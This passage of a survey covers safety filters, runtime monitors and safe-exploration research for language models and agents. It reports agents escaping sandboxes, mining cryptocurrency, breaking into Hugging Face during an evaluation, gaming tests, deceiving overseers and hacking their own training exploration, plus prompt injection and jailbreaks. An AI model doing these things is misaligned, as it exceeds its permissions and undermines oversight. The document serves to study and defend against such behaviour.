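The filters made the text more positive, but the barrier did little better than the blocklist at moderate settings. At $\gamma = 1$, where the score may never fall, one text degenerated into cheerful hashtags. In the 2024 experiment, the barrier rejected fewer tokens than the blocklist, but that experiment used a single opening sentence. In the later test, the barrier rejected more tokens than the blocklist at two of the four intermediate settings.

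The barrier guarantee still holds in one sense. If the opening text has a positive score and some permitted token always exists, the score never falls below zero. There is no modelling error, because the filter scores the exact text that would result from adding each token.

The guarantee applies only to the classifier's judgment, which can be wrong. In the 2024 experiment, the blocklist let through a text that told a future researcher, "The world is too great and your work is too tiny." The classifier had learned from finished texts and may misjudge unfinished ones. For example, it can reject "You are clumsy, but you have high aspirations!" before the second half is written. A later version of the method generates three tokens before checking the score, which helps with such sentences but takes longer when it has to compare many candidates.

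*BarrierSteer* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) applies the barrier inside the language model, to its hidden state, the list of numbers the model computes as it processes each token. A neural network learns to distinguish the hidden states of safe answers from those of unsafe ones, and the filter then uses a formula to nudge any unsafe state back towards the safe side. The method assumes simplified dynamics in which the filter can push the hidden state in any direction.

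The labels apply to whole answers, so the harmless opening words of a harmful answer count as unsafe too. The method substantially reduced the success of ten kinds of attack on four families of models. Tran and colleagues state that their guarantee holds only if the learned barrier captures the intended safety property. This is a weakness against attackers, who will look for harmful requests the classifier has not learned to recognize.

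A mathematically valid barrier is much easier to find for text than for a robot. *Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue* proves that controlling the first token alone is enough to make any function that meets mild assumptions a control barrier function. *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (2026), a survey, explains that a toxicity classifier qualifies as one for almost every choice of the model's weights. But a valid barrier only means that the filter can keep the score above zero, so even a useless classifier can be a valid barrier.

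Text has another advantage over physical motion because a program can erase it before anyone reads it, whereas a robot can't undo a collision. *RBCBF* uses this advantage to go back to an earlier point in the answer and apply barrier control from there.

### Recovery instead of refusal

Most guardrails for language models detect a dangerous output and block it. If the model is steering a car towards an obstacle, blocking its output can cause a crash. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces ReGuard, a reachability filter with a monitor that predicts failure and a fallback policy that tries to avoid it. Jaime Fernández Fisac and Andrea Bajcsy, who had worked on such filters for robots, led the project.

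ReGuard takes text descriptions as input but learns from outcomes in a simulator. Its safety margin is the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge for driving, and the budget minus the cart total for shopping. Using these margins avoids the need for a classifier of harmful text.

Suppose a shopping agent has a budget of \$50 and can remove at most five items before checkout. The cart contains five items at \$15 and five at \$9, for a total of \$120. If the agent removes the five expensive items, the total falls to \$45. If it removes a \$9 item first, the lowest total it can then reach is \$51, by removing four \$15 items. That first removal lowers the total to \$111 but makes failure certain. A reachability value would be negative at that point, while a filter that checks only the immediate result would rate the removal as an improvement.

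In the driving test, ReGuard reached the goal safely in 77.3% of runs and failed in 18.8%. GPT-5, with its thinking set to minimal, succeeded in 39.5%. A filter given exact coordinates instead of text succeeded in 85.2%, so relying on text lowered ReGuard's success rate by only 7.9 percentage points. The language models compared are all old now, and newer ones might do much better without help.

The monitor rarely raised false alarms, approving 99% of the actions after which its fallback could keep the car safe. Its serious weakness as a safety filter was that it also approved 44% of the actions after which the fallback failed, because it overestimated its own ability to recover.

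Pandya and colleagues also placed ReGuard behind three other language models as a filter and compared it with a guardrail that simply stopped the run when it detected danger. The stopping guardrail led to the fewest failures, since the simulation ended before the crash, but models using it reached the goal no more often than unfiltered models. All three models reached the goal most often with ReGuard.

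In the shopping test, ReGuard only matched GPT-4o without special training. Both stayed within the budget from seven of eight starting carts. In a third test, ReGuard gave spoken-style advice to a simulated driver, and the success rate rose from 44.9% to 64.2%. Pandya and colleagues had supplied the correct manoeuvre, so this tested how well ReGuard could persuade the driver.

Here the definition of "unsafe" is exact, but the method, like other learned filters, still loses the original reachability guarantee. It also needs a simulator that predicts outcomes reliably. Someone can write one for a shopping cart, but it is hard to imagine a good simulator of everything that could follow from an email.

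### Formal rules for agents that use tools

Agents built on language models act by calling tools, for example to open a file, send an email or make a payment. Each call has a name and arguments, so an ordinary program can check it without interpreting free text. However, a sequence of calls may cause harm even if each call is routine. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) points out that an instruction hidden in an email or web page can steer an agent into such a sequence, and that most defences in use check one call or prompt at a time.

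Suppose a company requires that an agent that has opened a confidential file must get approval before it emails anyone outside. As a formula, the rule is

$$G\big(\text{send}(a) \wedge \text{outside}(a) \wedge O\,\text{opened} \;\rightarrow\; O\,\text{approved}(a)\big).$$

$G$ again means "at every step", $O$ means "at some earlier step", and $a$ is the recipient's address. If the agent opens the salary file and then proposes an email to an outside address, the monitor blocks the call unless a user has already approved that address. Approval for a different address does not count, because $a$ must be the same on both sides of the rule.

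*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) describes Agent-C, a system that makes this kind of check before a call runs. Agent-C adds the proposed call to the record so far and tests whether the extended record still obeys the rules. *Formal Runtime Verification* uses an existing monitoring program, MonPoly, with a similar logic, which can refer to data such as addresses.

*MENTOR* (2026) applies the idea of shielding to the procedures that agents must follow, and *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) supervises agents with formal contracts. Both use versions of temporal logic for finite sequences, which suit agents because a task eventually ends. A classical shield can't enforce "the customer must eventually get a reply", but a monitor can stop an agent from closing the task until it has sent one.

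A monitor that checks only the next call is weaker than a full shield, which also checks whether the agent can still avoid breaking a rule later. Suppose every withdrawal must be followed by a matching deposit the same day. The monitor would allow a withdrawal even if the receiving account were closed, because the withdrawal itself breaks no rule, but the agent would then be unable to make the required deposit. To prevent this, the monitor would need a model of what the bank might do, much as a robot's shield needs a model of the cart.

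Within these limits, the guarantee holds better here than in the other methods. If a rule mentions only tool names and exact arguments, and every action passes through the monitor, the agent can't make a call that breaks it. The second condition is hard to meet, because an agent that can run its own code may be able to send an email without using the email tool. If the rule forbids sending "sensitive" information and a classifier decides what is sensitive, the monitor will miss whatever the classifier misses.

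A rule can also be enforced perfectly and still be wrong. The rule above doesn't stop an agent from leaking the salary file to someone inside the company, and it blocks a harmless lunch invitation to a customer if the agent has opened the file earlier that day. Because attacks are rare, even a low rate of such errors can make most alarms false. Suppose 10 of an agent's 10,000 calls are harmful. A monitor that catches all 10 and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest would raise about 110 alarms, about 100 of them false. Users who have to approve that many harmless calls may start approving them without reading them.

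*Formal Runtime Verification* examines detection and precision on two benchmarks for agent security, AgentDojo and STAC. It also examines whether such benchmarks contain enough information to evaluate rules about sequences. Because the study is offline, it can measure missed attacks and false alarms in existing records, but not how often an agent would still finish its task after the monitor blocked a call. Tests of these systems should report all three measures, because a monitor that blocked every call would miss no attacks but make the agent useless.

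### Use by leading laboratories

None of these papers reports that a leading AI laboratory uses its method in a released model. The closest known practice is to train separate models for helpfulness and safety and combine their scores. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues cite work of this kind from DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. Their paper classifies Meta's Llama 2 in two ways, first as a heuristic combination of scores and later as a method that uses the safety model as a constraint. Dai and colleagues say the weights used to combine Llama 2's scores were set by hand.

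Laboratories publish little about how they train their current models, so they may use constrained training without disclosing it. Some companies have taken part in the research. Several developers of InferenceGuard worked at Huawei, and one developer of HC-RLHF worked at Sony AI. HC-RLHF also had funding from two supporters of AI safety research, the Center for AI Safety and the Long-Term Future Fund. Most of the training and filtering experiments used models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and nobody has published evidence that the methods work as well on the much larger models that leading laboratories sell.

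## Arguments over whether safe RL matters for general-purpose AI

Researchers have argued since at least 2019 about how much safe RL can do for general-purpose AI. Sceptics object that someone still has to define harm to write the constraints, that a capable agent will learn to avoid accidents anyway, and that exploration in a simulator hurts nobody. The objection about simulators has weakened now that language agents train with real tools. Defining harm remains difficult, and several newer proposals try to get around the problem.

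### Whether constraints only move the alignment problem

Alignment means getting an AI system to behave as the people using it intend. A badly written reward function can prevent this, and so can a bad cost function. Suppose the cost for a self-driving taxi counts only its own collisions. The taxi might learn to pass so close to cyclists that they swerve into the kerb, and its recorded cost would stay at zero.

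In the Safety Gym paper, Ray and colleagues summarized this criticism as the charge that constrained RL is "simply moving the alignment problem around instead of solving it". They answered that nobody has to write the cost function by hand, because methods that learn a reward function from human judgments can learn a cost function in the same way. Dai and colleagues later did this for chatbots with Safe RLHF.

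They also conjectured that "don'ts" would carry over to new tasks better than goals. A reward function for assembling widgets is of little use to a robot assembling doodads, but a cost for hitting a person applies whatever the robot is building. If that is right, developers could learn such costs once and reuse them.

Later evidence on this is mixed. One safety filter can protect a machine across many tasks, but learned filters often work poorly in new surroundings. The filter that kept a robot from spilling Skittles, for example, was much less reliable with M&M's. Hitting a person is also an unusually easy harm to define, whereas the harm in explaining how a poison works depends on who is asking and why. A cost learned from one group of users may therefore be wrong for another.

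Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, give a different reason for keeping safety requirements separate from rewards. An agent can always seek more reward, but once it fully satisfies a well-chosen safety requirement, it has no reason to keep optimizing it. However, the agent still maximizes its reward, so it can still gain from harm that the cost function misses. If the taxi's cost function doesn't count close passes, for example, the taxi still saves time by squeezing past cyclists. The critics are right that constraints don't solve alignment, so developers shouldn't rely on them alone, but that is a poor reason to do without them.

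### Exploration that training imposes and exploration that the agent chooses

In 2019 and 2020, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger questioned the purpose of research on safe exploration. People often describe its aim as preventing accidents, but Hubinger argued that this is just part of making an agent capable, and so isn't really a safety problem. An agent with goals of its own already has a reason to avoid accidents, because a crash would keep it from reaching those goals.

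Hubinger still thought the research useful, but for another reason. A delivery robot in an unfamiliar building may look down a corridor before choosing a route, which helps it on the same delivery. An agent rewarded for each delivery will learn to explore like this by itself. It has no such reason to drive into a glass door to find out what happens, because only later versions of the policy would benefit. Designers therefore impose this second kind of exploration, for example by adding random actions or a bonus for varied behaviour. In Hubinger's view, safe exploration research is about making the imposed kind less harmful. This matters most when a system keeps learning in real use, where a crash does damage even if it produces useful data.

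Hubinger worried more about the exploration that an agent chooses for itself. Such an agent explores to get better at the goal it already has, not to find out whether that goal is the right one. In one example, the designers want an agent to reach the end of a maze, but the agent has learned to look for a green arrow. Exploring a larger maze will help it find the arrow. It won't test whether the designers wanted the arrow or the end of the maze, so exploration only makes it better at pursuing the wrong goal.

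Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that these are two nearly unrelated problems and should have different names. One is the engineering problem of training, say, a self-driving car without a single collision. Engineers can solve it by building their own knowledge into the training, as in Shah's example of shielding. The other is the danger that an agent explores in ways meant to deceive or hurt people. Shah also doubted that an agent's own goals would influence exploration across episodes, because a human-designed algorithm controls that exploration and trains the agent only to do well within each episode.

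Alex Ray, a joint first author of the Safety Gym paper, predicted without much confidence that the two kinds of exploration would eventually merge, as AI systems came to learn the way people do, without dividing their lives into episodes. Ray also thought that faster learning improved safety for now, because an agent that learns faster makes fewer mistakes along the way. Hubinger answered that merging the two kinds would not solve the main problem, because the agent would still explore only to serve its current goal.

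Safety Gym's methods address the engineering problem that Shah described, but they can't reveal whether an agent has learned the right goal. Hubinger's argument therefore shows that safe exploration covers only part of AI safety. How important that part is depends on whether mistakes during training can do damage.

### The forecast that training would move into the real world

In 2019, Ray and colleagues forecast that training would move from simulators into the real world. They had in mind power grids, recommender systems, and programs that answer questions about medical emergencies, as well as robots.

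For robots, the forecast has mostly not come true so far. Yang and colleagues trained their humanoid in simulation, and Zhang and colleagues trained household robots in simulated homes. Many robot models also start by copying recordings of people operating robots, which provides real-world experience without random trial and error. Wendl and colleagues tested safe learning on real hardware, but that still seems to be the exception.

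Chatbots don't fit the forecast well either. In RLHF, the reward model stands in for users during most of the training. The chatbot may write thousands of harmful answers, but nobody acts on them.

Agents that use software tools, however, can do harm while exploring. An agent learning to program has to run code on a real computer, even if the task is only an exercise. Developers usually confine the agent to a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain whatever it does, so the risk depends on how secure the sandbox is.

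*Let It Flow* (2025) describes a sandbox failure at Alibaba during the training of ROME, a language-model agent for programming and other work with tools. Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations coming from the training servers, including attempts to reach the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The researchers first suspected a faulty setting or an intruder. But the violations recurred over several training runs, and their timing matched episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code. The logs showed that the agent had started the actions that caused the violations.

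In the most striking case, the agent opened a remote-access connection to a computer outside the company. The researchers also found that it had diverted graphics processors to mine cryptocurrency. Neither action was requested in a prompt or needed for the tasks. The researchers responded by assembling training data about safe behaviour and building a system that generates adversarial test tasks.

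The mining was a real failure of safe exploration. It happened during RL training, wasted expensive computing power and exposed the company to legal trouble. It is less clear why the agent did it. The researchers call the behaviour an "instrumental" side effect of RL, which would mean it served some further aim, but they don't identify one.

A limit on average cost would have been poor protection, because the agent would have learned about the cost only by incurring it, and few designers would have thought to list mining as a cost. A safety filter suits the problem better. Ordinary software can block every outside connection not on an approved list, and whoever writes the list doesn't have to foresee how the agent might use a connection. Such a rule should have stopped the remote access, though not necessarily the misuse of processors inside the sandbox.

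In the best-known incident of 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation in July. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. Because the break-in happened during an evaluation, safer exploration during training would not necessarily have prevented it, though a filter on the agents' actions might have.

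The forecast was therefore wrong about robots, at least so far, but partly right about software agents. Ray and colleagues expected developers to train systems in the real world because good simulators would be too hard to build. For programming agents, developers had an easier option, since giving an agent a real computer is simpler than simulating one.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Filters are attractive for general-purpose models because they can work without assuming that the policy they supervise is safe, and nobody understands these models well enough to certify them directly. But a filter still needs a way to predict outcomes and a definition of harm.

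Dalrymple and colleagues want to meet these requirements for AI in general, in an approach they call guaranteed safe AI. It has three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world.
- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or at least puts a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

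A shield already has a world model, a safety specification and a verifier, in the form of its abstraction of the environment, its written rule and the program that computes the winning region. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing can't replace a proof of safety for very capable systems. Testers spent months on ChatGPT before its release, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day.

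They rank the possible versions of each component by how much safety each would provide if it worked. The table gives examples from each scale, with the level in brackets.

| Component | Weak | Intermediate | Strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | A learned simulator that nobody can inspect (1) | Models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited (3) | No model, because the specification holds in every possible world (5) |
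| Safety specification | The intuitions of human judges (1) | Handwritten rules for a few properties that are easy to formalize (3) | Everything people want, in every context (7) |
| Verifier | Improvised tests (1) | An automated search for failures that also examines the system's internal states (5) | A proof short enough for people to read and check (10) |

In Dalrymple and colleagues' framework, a rule that a robot must stay half a metre away from people is a level 3 specification. They require a verifier at level 8 or above for strong guarantees.

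Even a perfect proof is only as good as the world model. Suppose the model is wrong with a probability of at most $\epsilon$ at each step. A policy that the verifier has proved safe for $n$ steps then stays safe in the real world with a probability of at least

$$(1-\epsilon)^n.$$

The policy has at least a 99.9% chance of staying safe for 1,000 steps if $\epsilon$ is one in a million, but that guarantee drops to about 37% if $\epsilon$ is one in a thousand.

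Dalrymple and colleagues offer several replies to the objection that the world is too complicated to model. The model can include its own uncertainty, so that a poor model gives a weak guarantee instead of a false one. Every other safety strategy also relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. They also argue that if AI systems become able to reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. This last argument isn't very convincing, because an attacker needs to predict the consequences of only one plan that works, while the safety model has to cover every plan that might work.

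People are especially hard to model. The proposal is to give each person a set of possible behaviours and have the verifier check all of them, much as the corridor shield allowed for every move the cart could make. This avoids having to predict what someone will do, but it makes the system very cautious, because few actions are safe around people who might do anything.

Defining harm is harder still. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person who follows it. The rule could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes to be harmful, but then the verifier would need a reliable way to read the chatbot's beliefs. Developers could also use a measurable proxy for harm, but a system that optimizes strongly may find cases where the proxy doesn't match actual harm. For a household robot, the proposed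 specification includes "ensuring no harm comes to humans", which leaves harm undefined.

The approach looks much more practical for narrow properties. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesizers that provably can't make certain pathogens, and AI translation of programs from one language to another, with a proof that both versions do the same thing. For translation, the world model is mostly a description of the program's inputs, and the specification can be exact.

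### A filter for conversations

In *Human-AI Safety*, Andrea Bajcsy and Jaime Fisac similarly argue for combining control engineering with AI safety. Control engineers know how to analyse feedback loops, in which an action that looks harmless now can make a later accident unavoidable. But they rely on hand-built descriptions and rigid models of human behaviour. AI researchers have flexible models of language and people, but their safety methods mostly evaluate one output at a time.

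Bajcsy and Fisac separate what people value from what they need. They put values in the objective, where the system can trade them off against each other, and treat needs, such as avoiding injury or financial ruin, as constraints that the system must always satisfy.

In their example, a child who is home alone asks a chatbot how to make popcorn. The chatbot tells the child to microwave the kernels in a bowl. Nothing harmful has happened yet, but the child may pick a metal bowl and start a fire. A safety filter would look ahead and change the answer to specify a microwave-safe bowl.

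Bajcsy and Fisac apply the reachability game from robotics to conversation. The state is the AI system's internal summary of the interaction. The system chooses what to say, and an imagined adversary chooses the worst thing the person might plausibly do next. The filter checks each answer against a fallback policy, as the filters for robots do. Bajcsy and Fisac also prove a corresponding safety theorem.

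However, the theorem covers only failures that the AI system can detect. If a remark hurts a user and the system doesn't detect the harm, the guarantee still formally holds. The theorem also assumes that people behave within the range that the designers consider plausible. If that range is wide, the filter would block almost any cooking advice because it could lead to an accident. If it is narrow, the guarantee doesn't cover a child who does something odd.

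Bajcsy and Fisac hope that language models can supply much of the missing definition of harm. They showed GPT-4 a conversation like the one about popcorn, and it flagged that the bowl might not be microwave-safe. They describe this as anecdotal evidence, and today's models are far more capable. But identifying a hazard in a finished conversation is easier than predicting everything a person might do with an answer. Their later driving and shopping experiments with ReGuard avoided this difficulty by measuring failure directly in simulators.

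### Critics of guaranteed safety

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a co-author's defence of the original proposal, names an article by Andrew Dickson and a talk by Zac Hatfield-Dodds as the most substantive critiques. Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like the complete rules a proof requires, and that even with such rules, nobody could measure the starting conditions accurately enough to prove much about the real world.

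In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds said that one kind of proposal would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He was more positive about using AI to write verified software, but didn't accept it as a substitute for work on the safety of generally capable AI. He expected developers who built only verified tools to lose out to competitors.

A commenter on the LessWrong page for *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* thought the ambitious version of the proposal would probably fail even with vast amounts of AI labour. The commenter thought the hard part was getting a model that predicts the world at all well. To approve a piece of code, for instance, the model would have to distinguish safe code from code with an undiscovered security flaw. The same objection applies to Bajcsy and Fisac's approach, which needs a model of how people respond to what a machine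 tells them.

Since then, AI systems have become much better at writing proofs, which helps with the verifier but not directly with the other two components. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, has run a programme based on these ideas since 2024. David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, wrote in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he had cancelled a planned competition for machine-learning teams because he expected leading AI companies to develop many of the necessary capabilities anyway.

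The programme also changed its aim, which had been to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper". By May 2026, Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, considered timely international agreement on this less likely. The programme now focuses on tools for mathematical modelling and proof, with cybersecurity as the first application. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall.

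This is a sensible retreat from the original ambition. Software is the area where a world model can be nearly exact, and ROME's training shows that a secure boundary around an agent has practical value. As AI systems take over the proving, Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people still have to check carefully and which critics had already identified as the weak point.

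### Caution in unfamiliar situations

Plaut argues in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* that an agent may be able to avoid some harm without a definition of it, by being careful whenever a situation is unlike those in its training. Suppose a robot has learned to make coffee on an empty counter, and one day there is a vase in the way. It can't learn from its training data whether breaking the vase is good, bad or unimportant. Training on more examples would cover vases, but the world will always contain something new. Plaut wants the robot to recognize that the situation is unfamiliar and then ask for help or do something it knows is safe.

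A small problem that Plaut calls "Heaven or Hell" shows why some outside help is necessary. An agent has two actions, one leading to a reward of 1 at every step forever and the other to 0 forever. The agent can't tell which is which without trying one, and its first choice is permanent. No learning algorithm can guarantee a good result without further information. Much of the theory of safe RL avoids this problem by assuming that no single mistake does too much harm.

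Plaut and collaborators proved that an agent can do better if it has a mentor to ask. The agent follows an ordinary learning algorithm but asks the mentor what to do in any state too unlike those it has seen. Over time, the rate at which it asks approaches zero, and so does the reward it loses per step compared with the mentor, even if some mistakes are irreparable. In a second theorem, the agent has no mentor but can fall back on a safe action that earns nothing. It starts by acting only in familiar states and carefully tests less familiar ones, much like a safety filter whose safe set grows with experience.

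Both results assume that similar states call for similar actions. In the version without a mentor, the reward can't drop suddenly between neighbouring states. This is often reasonable for a robot arm but less so for a computer, where changing one character in a command can delete a folder instead of listing its contents. The proof with a mentor also assumes that the agent can measure exactly how unfamiliar a state is.

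Detecting unfamiliar situations has proved difficult. In the video game CoinRun, an agent learned to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the right-hand wall, just as Hubinger's agent might run to the wrong place in the maze. Plaut and collaborators let the agent hand over to an expert when it was unsure. Several sophisticated methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs did no better than asking for help at random. One of the two best methods asked for help with a fixed probability at each step, so the agent was more likely to get help the longer it went without finding the coin. That works only because going to the wrong place in CoinRun does no damage.

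Results with language agents were more encouraging. Plaut and collaborators tested 12 models on 144 simulated tool-use tasks, adding instructions to quit if the agent couldn't rule out harm or needed more information. On a scale from 0 to 3, scored by another language model, average safety rose by 0.40 and helpfulness fell by only 0.03. The experiment used only one benchmark and didn't separate the effect of letting the models quit from the effect of reminding them about safety, so the reminder may explain the improvement.

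This approach partly answers the complaint that someone must write the cost function, because an unfamiliar situation can serve as a rough warning of danger. But it misses harm in familiar situations, and a deceptive agent could pretend to be confident. Plaut acknowledges this and presents the method as part of training an agent to be unsure of its true objective, so that asking for help is in its interest. The method isn't meant to catch an agent that is already working against people.

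### Exploring motives as well as actions

Riché, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety*, return to Hubinger's concern about which goals an agent learns. They argue that a language model in RL training explores different actions and different reasons for them at the same time. By reasons they mean high-level patterns inside the model that influence its behaviour in many situations, and they do not claim that the model has feelings.

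An agent's reward is very weak evidence of its reasons for acting. A programming agent that writes a clean solution and one that uses a trick to pass the tests can earn the same reward. An agent that is helpful and one that only pretends to be can even take the same actions throughout training, but they may behave very differently later.

Riché and colleagues see an opportunity in this. A constraint on actions can block behaviour that earns a high reward, so training may favour ways around the constraint, perhaps through deception. Influencing the model's reasons need not reduce its reward, so there should be less pressure to evade the influence. If so, this is an argument against relying on cost limits for very capable agents.

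Inoculation prompting is an existing technique that fits the idea. Arb Research, in its annual review of AI safety, describes it as asking for mild misbehaviour during training so that a model that misbehaves this way doesn't become more inclined to misbehave in general. Riché and colleagues cite Anthropic research in which such prompts changed how a model behaved in new situations but not in training. They also suggest discarding training examples that show bad motives and giving models a way to report tasks with exploitable scoring.

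They admit that the evidence is suggestive and doesn't separate the effect of motives from that of actions. A model might also learn to describe its motives as good while something else drives its behaviour. Nobody can yet measure motives reliably, whereas a cost limit at least applies to countable events.

Riché and colleagues also warn about exploration hacking, in which a model deliberately controls what it explores to influence its own training. They cite a demonstration in which a model produced high-reward behaviour that expressed its preferred motives, and evidence that leading models already meet some of the requirements for exploration hacking. Hubinger had suggested that an agent aware of its training might explore strategically across episodes, while Shah had doubted that ordinary RL would produce such behaviour. The demonstration makes Hubinger's worry more plausible, but it doesn't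 show that ordinary training would lead a model to do this unprompted.

Even if developers shaped an agent's motives, they would still need safe exploration to control what it can do while it learns. An agent that opens a connection out of its sandbox creates the same security risk whether or not it means well.
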